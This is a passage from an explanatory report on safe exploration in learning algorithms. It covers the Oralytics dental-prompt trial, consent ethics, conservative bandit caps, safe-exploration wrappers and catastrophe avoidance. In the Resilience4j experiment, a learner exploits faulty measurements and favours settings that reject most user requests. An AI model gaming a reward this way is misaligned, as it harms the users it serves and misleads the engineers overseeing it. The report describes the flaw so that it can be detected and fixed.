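The published list dates some of the last group to 2024, after the trial had ended. Together, the faults affected 109 participant-days, or about 2% of the total. Stored schedules accounted for 94 of these. Phones must also have used stored schedules on many ordinary days, because a phone fetched a new schedule only when its owner opened the app.

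The worst problems occurred where no fallback applied. Early in the trial, staff noticed on their dashboard that few participants had any prompts scheduled. The algorithm was working, but the program that passed its schedules to the phones stopped waiting for them too soon and sent some people blank schedules. Engineers fixed this on the next business day. The team graded faults red, yellow or green by urgency and graded this one green, the category for matters that analysts need to know about. But the affected participants received no prompts, which is the harm the fallbacks were supposed to prevent. The log could also list prompts that nobody received, so the team recorded which people and decisions were affected.

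The researchers also had to exclude seven participants, 9% of those enrolled, because an engineering error saved their data incorrectly. Far more data was lost this way than through the logged faults, and a procedure for choosing actions can't recover incorrectly saved data.

*Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) compares Oralytics with MiWaves, a trial of prompts to reduce cannabis use among 122 people aged 18 to 25. According to *MiWaves Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2024), MiWaves used the same type of curve and the same limits as Oralytics. Its fallback was also a coin toss, and three faults triggered it. On the first day, staff removed some fraudulent participants without passing the change to the algorithm, and one person received the decision meant for another. A probability check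 would not catch this mix-up, since both decisions came from valid probabilities. Monitoring detected no probability outside the limits and no unreasonable number of prompts in either trial.

### Evidence that the algorithm learned

To test whether the algorithm had learned, Trella and colleagues compared the real trial with simulated ones. For each of 16 contexts, they used the trial's data to build a simulation in which prompts had no benefit in that context, then ran the algorithm in it 500 times. If the algorithm's estimates in the real trial were far from those in the simulations, chance was an unlikely explanation.

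The algorithm learned that an evening prompt helps people who had brushed poorly, received few prompts and not opened the app the day before, and that a morning prompt does not help people who had brushed almost ideally, received prompts fairly often and opened the app. The estimated benefit of a morning prompt also rose steadily for poor brushers who had received prompts fairly often and not opened the app. The simulations produced similar rises by chance, although this third pattern looked just as convincing on a plot as the other two.

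This evidence concerns particular contexts, and a few of the 16 might stand out by luck. It does not show that the learned policy improved brushing more than deciding each prompt by coin toss would have, because every participant received the same intervention, with no comparison group. Trella and colleagues left the planned analysis of the prompts' overall effect to later work.

Later studies of the data found a problem with timing. Participants had stated their usual brushing times before the trial, and the system never updated them. *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (2026) reports that people's actual brushing times can drift away from such fixed times. *SigmaScheduling* (2025) used brushing times from 68 of the participants to test a method that accounts for uncertainty about when people will brush when scheduling prompts. A prompt that arrives after someone has brushed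 can't improve that session, so badly timed prompts would make the measured benefit too small. More exploration would not have solved this, because the algorithm could choose whether to send a prompt but not when.

A randomised follow-up trial compares standard instruction and feedback with the same care plus personalised coaching through Oralytics. According to Tundra Space's *Personalized Digital Behavior Change Interventions to Optimize Oral Hygiene Behaviors*, participants follow their instructions for 19 weeks while researchers automatically collect data on how often and how long participants brush. The trial can show whether the coaching works as a package, but it won't separate the benefit of the algorithm's learning from the benefit of receiving prompts at all.

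### Who pays for exploration, and who agreed to it

A person who gets a randomly chosen action bears the burden of it, while much of the benefit goes to people who use the system later. This was also true among the participants in Oralytics. The algorithm used its prior from the pilot until 15 people had joined, which the team expected to take about five weeks. The first participants therefore spent about half of their ten weeks helping to train a model that mainly benefited later participants.

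*Exploring or Exploiting?* (Bird, Barocas and colleagues, 2016) called the ethical questions about autonomous experimentation systems urgent because these systems were reaching transport, health and other infrastructure that large populations depend on. Such experiments are most objectionable when people do not know they are part of one. *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, in Issues in Science and Technology, contrasts medical research, which has had ethical codes since 1947, with social media and generative AI, whose constant experiments on people have no institutional checks.

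Defenders of exploration can reply that an untested default also harms people. If a clinic's app never sends prompts, a patient who would gain 10 seconds from each one loses 10 seconds at every decision. An algorithm that has learned of the benefit and sends prompts at the 0.8 limit would cut the average loss to 2 seconds. Nobody consented to the larger loss either, and the clinic would not notice it because its records contain no prompts.

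This is a good argument for testing defaults, but it covers only actions that might plausibly be best for the person receiving them. It does not justify randomizing over an option already known to be harmful. For example, Trella and colleagues note that in a trial of a drug with side effects, the patient's condition would first restrict which actions the algorithm may choose. The argument also does not show that an operator may explore without asking people to agree. If exploration is as reasonable as its defenders believe, many people should be willing to do so.

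The Oralytics researchers asked participants for consent. UCLA's ethics board approved the study and its consent procedures, the researchers registered it publicly, and participants knew that it would last ten weeks. Staff also checked every day how many prompts people were getting. Someone who opens a news page or a video app has usually accepted only general terms of use, which is much weaker evidence that they agreed to an experiment, and the exploration may never end. A separate consent form for each random headline would be out of proportion to the harm. The case for asking is stronger when the stakes are higher, and a product that gives health advice is closer to the trial than to the news page, even if it runs the same code as the news page.

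Consent also determines whom the system learns about. Oralytics excluded people who would not agree to data collection, people without a smartphone or home Wi-Fi, and people whose living situation was too erratic for consistent measurements. They avoided the risks of exploration, but a clinic that later gave them the learned policy would be trying it on them for the first time.

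## Rules that cap the loss against the default policy

Epsilon-greedy's guarantee of at least 1 − ε of the default policy's reward holds only on average, so an unlucky run can fall below it. Conservative bandit algorithms instead keep a running total of reward, and try a new action only when the total would stay above the required minimum even if the action failed. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) introduces the idea with a fictional company that wants to improve its website but can't lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point.

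### A pessimistic count of rewards

The operator chooses α, the largest acceptable loss as a share of the default's reward. If μ₀ is the default's average reward and μ(a) is that of action a, the actions a₁, …, a_t taken so far must satisfy

μ(a₁) + … + μ(a_t) ≥ (1 − α)·μ₀·t

after every decision t. The system doesn't know the average rewards of new actions, so it replaces each with a lower confidence bound, the lowest average that the data so far plausibly allow. Each decision then has three steps.

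1. An upper-confidence-bound method proposes an action.
2. The system adds up μ₀ for every time it took the default, the current lower bound for every time it took a new action, and the lower bound of the proposed action.
3. If the total is at least (1 − α)·μ₀·t, the system takes the proposed action. Otherwise it takes the default.

Average rewards lie between 0 and 1 in this setting, so the system counts an untried action's reward as zero. Each play of the default adds α·μ₀ to the margin, which lets the system build up enough for another trial.

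### What 10,000 default plays pay for

Suppose the default article on a news page has a known click rate of 5%, and the operator sets α to 0.05. Each default play adds 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 clicks to the margin. A trial that counts as zero uses up 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 clicks, as much as 19 default plays add. After 10,000 default plays, which earn 500 clicks on average, the condition for m further trials that earn nothing is

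500 ≥ 0.0475 × (10,000 + m)

so m can be at most 526. That is 5% of the 10,526 plays, the same share that epsilon-greedy explores at ε = 0.05. The default's click rate cancels out of this calculation, so the share would be the same for a default that gets clicks on 1% of displays.

The rule improves on epsilon-greedy only when the evidence shows that a new article gets some clicks. The table gives the number of trials that the same 10,000 default plays would allow, assuming that the lower bound is three standard errors below the observed click rate and that the observed rate stays equal to the true rate.

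| Click rate of the new article | Trials before the page must return to the default |
|---|---|
| 0% | 526 |
| 4% | about 940 |
| 5% | about 2,160 |
| 6% | no limit |

With the 6% article, the lower bound rises fast enough that the margin never runs out, and even 4,100 default plays would have been enough. Epsilon-greedy with the same fixed default would still limit all new articles to a combined 5% of displays.

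These figures depend heavily on how the system calculates its bounds. Wu and colleagues' simplest formula allows for rewards that vary much more than clicks do, so an operator would need bounds designed for clicks. With nine new articles and a 5% risk of error, the simplest formula gives a range of 0.30 either side of the observed rate after 526 trials. That is six times the default's click rate, so the system would still count the 6% article's click rate as zero.

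The margin can also grow very large. A page with 10,000 visits a day that showed only its default for 200 days would have built up enough margin for about 105,000 failed trials. It could then go more than ten days without a click and still satisfy the condition. Restarting the count each morning would limit the failures to about 500 a day, but the page would have to rebuild its margin every day.

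### The guarantee and its price

Wu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the condition holds after every decision, where δ is the risk the operator accepts that a confidence bound is wrong. The guarantee covers the expected rewards of the actions taken, not the observed rewards, which vary by chance. Over 10,000 plays of the default, the number of clicks has a standard deviation of about 22, so about one run in eight would get fewer than 475 clicks even with no exploration.

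*A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies the cap to the rewards actually received, but assumes that the default always pays the same known amount. This assumption would suit a fixed payment better than clicks. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that when actions also change later conditions, no learner can guarantee to match the default's actual reward at all times.

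The price of the cap is slower learning. Over n decisions with K new actions, an ordinary upper-confidence-bound method has a regret of order √(nKL), where L grows only logarithmically. The conservative version adds a term of order

K·L / (α·μ₀)

so halving α doubles the extra loss. In the news example, 1/(α·μ₀) is 400. The extra loss is much smaller if the default is nearly the best action and the others are clearly worse, because playing the default then costs little and the system soon discards the alternatives. Wu and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no algorithm can avoid an extra loss of order K/(α·μ₀). This is true even if the condition only has to hold at the end.

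A simpler way to meet the condition is to play the default until the margin could cover all the losses that later learning might cause. This multiplies the whole regret by about 1/(α·μ₀), so mixing default plays with trials gives far less regret over a long run.

If the operator doesn't know the default's average reward, the system can estimate it with confidence bounds too, and the extra loss stays of the same order. The bounds also assume that average rewards are fixed, which is a harder problem. On a page like MSN's, where click rates change within days, yesterday's clicks could make an article's lower bound too high. Wu and colleagues offer a variant that counts only rewards already received and treats the next one as zero. It works no matter how the rewards of new actions change, as long as the default always gives the same reward, but their proven bound on the extra loss grows with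 1/(α·μ₀)².

### Extending the cap to contexts

In *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*, Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2016) extend the rule to systems that see a context before each choice. They assume the average reward is a weighted sum of numerical features of the context and action, with unknown weights. The system proposes the action with the highest estimated reward under the most favourable weights that fit the data. It then estimates the total reward of its past trials and the proposed action under the least favourable weights that fit, adds the default's known rewards, and takes the action only if the result satisfies the cap.

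The same weights apply in every context, so evidence from one group of readers can justify trials with another. Kazerouni and colleagues prove that the system has to return to the default only a limited number of times, however long it runs. In their simulations, the default was the tenth-best of 100 actions. An ordinary upper-confidence-bound method broke the cap in many of the first 1,000 rounds, especially when α was small. The conservative method never broke it, but began with a run of default plays that was longer for smaller α.

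The cap covers the total over all contexts, so it doesn't protect any particular group. If one region supplies 5% of a page's clicks, a cap of 5% would allow that region's clicks to fall to zero if clicks elsewhere stayed the same. To protect each region, an operator would need a separate count for each one and would have to wait longer in small regions before trying anything.

### When users compare two options

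Some systems show a user two items, such as two answers from a language model, and learn only which one the user prefers. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) defines an item's score as its probability of beating the best available item, so the best item scores 1/2. Its cap requires the total score of the better item in each pair to stay above 1 − α times the default's total.

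The test that Kazerouni and colleagues use can fail when the feedback consists of comparisons between items. Comparisons show how much items differ in quality but not how good they are, so two items that users like equally could both be excellent or both be poor. A pessimistic estimate of total quality may therefore stay low forever, and the system keeps returning to the default. Deb and colleagues prove that the regret can then grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Their own test uses only differences in quality between items.

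When a system shows items in pairs, its fallback is to show the default beside a promising item whose quality relative to the default is still very uncertain. This pair satisfies the cap however poor the second item is, and the system keeps learning. Showing the default beside itself would provide no information, because any choice between two identical items would be random. SmartOverclock similarly continued its random trials after it returned to normal speed. With pairs, however, a user may still have to read a poor answer next to the good one.

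In simulations with α = 0.05 and 10,000 rounds, an unconstrained learner's total score fell to 83.9% of the default's and stayed below the required 95% for about the first 100 rounds. The conservative learner never fell below 99.1%, but its regret was 1.39 times the unconstrained learner's. Always choosing the default led to 3.5 times the conservative learner's regret. Deb and colleagues tuned the confidence ranges to be much narrower than their proof requires, so these results don't test the guarantee.

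### An experiment with fault-handling settings

Barot and Borkhatariya (2026) tested a looser form of protection in *When Online Adaptation of Resilience Policies Hurts*, using Resilience4j, a Java library for handling failures in the services a program calls. Its circuit breaker stops sending requests to a service after too many have failed, its retry setting resends failed requests, and its bulkhead limits how many requests can be in progress at once. Engineers usually choose these settings once, although the best choice depends on what is going wrong.

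Every minute, the researchers' program chose among 30 combinations of settings, using the type of upper-confidence-bound method Yahoo's researchers had tested. Its reward was higher when responses were fast and errors were rare. During exploration, it repeatedly chose strict circuit breakers that rejected most requests. In at least one test scenario, 16 of the 30 combinations made more than half of all requests fail.

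Barot and Borkhatariya then added three safeguards.

- They removed every combination whose circuit breaker could open when fewer than 45% of requests failed, or could count a response within the 500-millisecond target as too slow. This left 14 of the 30.
- If a combination's recent average reward was more than 1.0 below the best one's, the program rested it for 30 minutes before trying it again.
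- They limited the reward for one minute to no less than −2. Before that, a minute in which every request failed scored about −20.

The researchers describe the resting rule as a simple form of conservative exploration. Unlike Wu and colleagues' rule, it doesn't compare the total reward with the default policy's, so it doesn't cap the loss.

The table compares the default settings with the program before and after the changes. A request counts as failed if the user got an error or waited more than a second. All rewards use the new limit of −2.

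| Scenario | Default: reward, failures | Before safeguards | After safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate faults | −2.00, 0.1% | +0.44, 0.3% | +0.26, 0.1% |
| Severe faults | −2.00, 1.0% | −1.86, 9.4% | −1.82, 5.8% |
| Error storm (30% of calls fail) | −2.00, 32.5% | −0.85, 31.4% | −0.32, 9.4% |
| Delays that come and go | −0.84, 0.0% | −0.76, 8.5% | −0.45, 2.3% |

Barot and Borkhatariya say that their first design lost to the default in all of these scenarios except the one with moderate faults. This seems to contradict the table, but the two results use different rewards. Under the original reward, a few minutes of total failure outweighed many good ones. The table uses the limited reward, under which a minute of total failure lowers the reward no more than a minute of slow responses, and the first design beats the default in all four scenarios.

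The limited reward also makes the default easy to beat. The default was too slow in every minute of three scenarios, so it always scored −2 there, the lowest score any design could get. User-visible failures give a more useful comparison. The safeguards greatly reduced them in the error storm, but the default still caused fewer of them than the final design under severe faults and intermittent delays. An operator who cares most about completed requests would keep the default in those two scenarios.

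The choice of learner mattered less than the safeguards. A simpler method that ignored the context did not differ significantly from the full program when both used the list of 14. The shorter list raised the simpler method's reward under moderate faults from −0.35 to +0.05. Trying all 14 combinations still sacrificed some reward. Under moderate faults, the first design earned more than the final one because it happened to settle on a good combination after trying only five.

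The evidence is limited. All the tests ran on one laptop with artificial faults and a single pattern of use. The researchers ran the final design three times in each of the four scenarios and the alternatives once. They also used the same kind of tests to choose which combinations to remove and then to measure the benefit.

### A count based on faulty measurements

An earlier version of the experiment appeared to succeed under moderate faults, with the program recording an error rate of 0.10%, but the software that simulated users recorded failures on 94.5% of requests.

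Two mistakes caused this. The researchers had written the circuit breakers' limits as fractions, but Resilience4j takes percentages, so it treated 0.50 as half a percent and stopped sending requests after the first error. The program also counted errors only among requests that got past the circuit breaker, while rejected requests lowered the recorded response time because they took almost no time. The learner therefore preferred the settings that rejected the most requests.

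A cap on losses would not have helped, because it would have been calculated from the same rewards. Trials that harmed users would have added to the margin and given the system more freedom to continue. Barot and Borkhatariya now measure each request at the point where the user sees the result, compare the program's figures with those of the simulated users on every run, and read the settings back from the library after each change. They also treat results that look too good as probable errors until they can explain them.

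### One disaster within the average

A cap on the total loss still allows a harmful action once the default policy has earned enough reward to offset the harm. Suppose the worst article on the news page could offend readers so badly that it lost the page 100 clicks. A pessimistic count that included this loss would require about 40,000 default plays before each trial of an unknown article, but would still permit the trial. That may be reasonable for clicks, but not if the worst outcome is a death.

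*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) raises this objection to exploration in general, noting that epsilon-greedy and methods that favour unexplored actions "make no attempt to avoid these dangerous situations". With ten actions, one of them disastrous, epsilon-greedy at ε = 0.1 takes the disastrous one with probability 0.01 on each decision, and has a 63% chance of taking it at least once in 100 decisions. Wu and colleagues' rule would delay the disaster but make it more certain, because an upper-confidence-bound method always proposes an untried action before it settles on the others. The system would therefore take the disastrous action once it had accumulated enough reward to cover the possible loss.

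A stricter rule can limit the harm from each decision. Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026), in *Safety by Design*, consider choices such as a drug dose, where a larger dose increases both the average side effects and their variability. They require the actual side effects for each patient to stay below a limit τ with probability at least 1 − δ. A dose meets this requirement if

g·(c + κ·√(2·ln(1/δ))) ≤ τ

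where g is the strength of the dose from 0 to 1, c is the patient's average side effect at full strength, and κ measures the random variation. Suppose c is 4, κ is 1 and τ is 5. A rule that limited only the average would allow the full dose, and if the variation followed a normal curve, about 16% of such patients would exceed the limit. With δ = 0.01, the stricter rule allows a strength of at most 0.71.

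The algorithm doesn't know c in advance, so it uses a pessimistic estimate and starts with a low dose. It can fall back to a dose of zero, which is always safe in this model. At δ = 0.01, about ten patients in a trial of 1,000 could still exceed the limit, and the rule doesn't restrict by how much.

Averages are especially misleading when a single failure ends everything. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) multiply the chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round instead of adding up rewards. A system with a 99.9% chance of surviving each round has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds. They prove that, in general, a learner must either keep asking a mentor for help or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually. If the mentor's policy is simple enough to learn, the learner can ask less and less often and still do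 nearly as well as the mentor.

Some measures of success fail to count irreversible harm. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) gives the example of an agent that can enter either "Heaven" or "Hell" and never leave. If regret compares the agent only with the best it could do from its current position, an agent in Hell has zero regret, because every action there is equally bad. Comparing a system with its default policy only from the present onwards has the same weakness, because the system can match the default after a bad action has left both of them unable to do well.

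Designers can forbid the actions they know to be dangerous, as Microsoft did with its support assistant. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* argues that this works when only a few things can go wrong, but that the designers of a system that runs a power grid are unlikely to foresee every failure. A person can be asked to approve risky trials, but the system may explore too often or too quickly for anyone to keep up.

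### When the fallback can still recover

A fallback can undo a bad action only if the trusted policy still works in the situation the action created. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggests limiting exploration to actions from which the trusted policy can recover. For example, if a robot helicopter is descending at 10 metres per second and its trusted controller can slow it by 5 metres per second every second, the controller needs 10 metres to stop the descent. If switching controllers takes half a second, the helicopter falls another 5 metres, so exploration has to end at least 15 metres above the ground.

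*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) applies a similar idea to a program that explores an unfamiliar map. The program takes a step only if it expects to be able to return. In one test, it avoided a move that looked unsafe, then reassessed it after seeing more of the map. A program that favoured unexplored places without checking that it could return got stuck.

Both approaches need a way to predict where an action will lead. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) avoids this need by making a strong assumption: the fallback is a controller known to reach a goal, such as balancing a pendulum upright. The method combines this slower controller with a trained policy that may earn high rewards but fail at its task. The trained policy comes with a value estimate, which predicts the reward still to come from the current state. At each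 step, the wrapper chooses between the two as follows:

1. If the system has reached the goal, it normally uses the fallback.
2. Otherwise, it compares the current value estimate with a stored one. If the estimate has risen by at least a set amount ν, it uses the trained policy and stores the new estimate.
3. If the estimate has not risen enough, it uses the trained policy with a probability that shrinks over time.
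4. In all other cases, it uses the fallback.

The guarantee has two main assumptions. The value estimate must have an upper limit, and the fallback must eventually reach the goal from every state with probability at least q. Under these assumptions, Malaniya and colleagues prove that the combined system also reaches the goal with probability at least q.

The proof works because the system eventually stops using the trained policy. Each use under step 2 raises the stored estimate by at least ν. If the estimate starts at −400 and cannot exceed 0, and ν is 20, step 2 can use the trained policy at most 20 times. The probabilities in step 3 must have a finite sum. If the probability starts at 1 and falls by 5% at each step, the sum is 20, so step 3 uses the trained policy at most 20 times on average. After the last use, the fallback stays in control and can reach the goal from wherever the trained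 policy has left the system. A constant probability, like the ε in epsilon-greedy, would break the proof because the system would keep using the trained policy indefinitely.

This guarantee doesn't limit how long the system will take. In the pendulum test, ν was only about 0.016, so a stored estimate that started at −400 could rise about 26,000 times, while each attempt lasted 200 steps. The researchers also prove time limits, but only under stronger assumptions about how quickly the fallback works.

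They tested the wrapper in four simulated tasks. In one, an underwater vehicle had to reach an opening at the surface while avoiding a contaminated zone. The table shows the average total reward and the share of 100 attempts that reached the goal, under a setting that limited the trained policy's role.

| Quality of the trained policy | Trained policy alone | Fallback alone | Wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
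| Weak | −5,824, 5% | −660, 100% | −1,889, 100% |
| Intermediate | −2,983, 1% | −660, 100% | −1,293, 100% |
| Good | −539, 100% | −660, 100% | −498, 100% |

The wrapper reached the goal every time, even with a weak policy, but with that policy it earned far less reward than the fallback would have earned alone. A wrapper can therefore keep the fallback's ability to reach the goal without keeping its reward. This wrapper has no cap like Wu and colleagues', which addresses that loss.

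Giving the trained policy more control could also leave the fallback too little time. In a task with a treasure-collecting robot, one setting let a good trained policy choose about 72% of the actions, and only 6 of 100 attempts ended at the goal. The proof still applied, but the attempts ended before the fallback could finish.

Malaniya and colleagues state that the wrapper doesn't detect or prevent collisions, so a vehicle could reach its goal after hitting something on the way. The guarantee also holds only if the fallback works from every state, so it doesn't cover systems where the worst accidents are possible. For example, no controller can fly a helicopter that has already crashed. Designers could keep the trained policy away from states that the fallback can't handle, but that would require the kind of prediction that the wrapper avoids.
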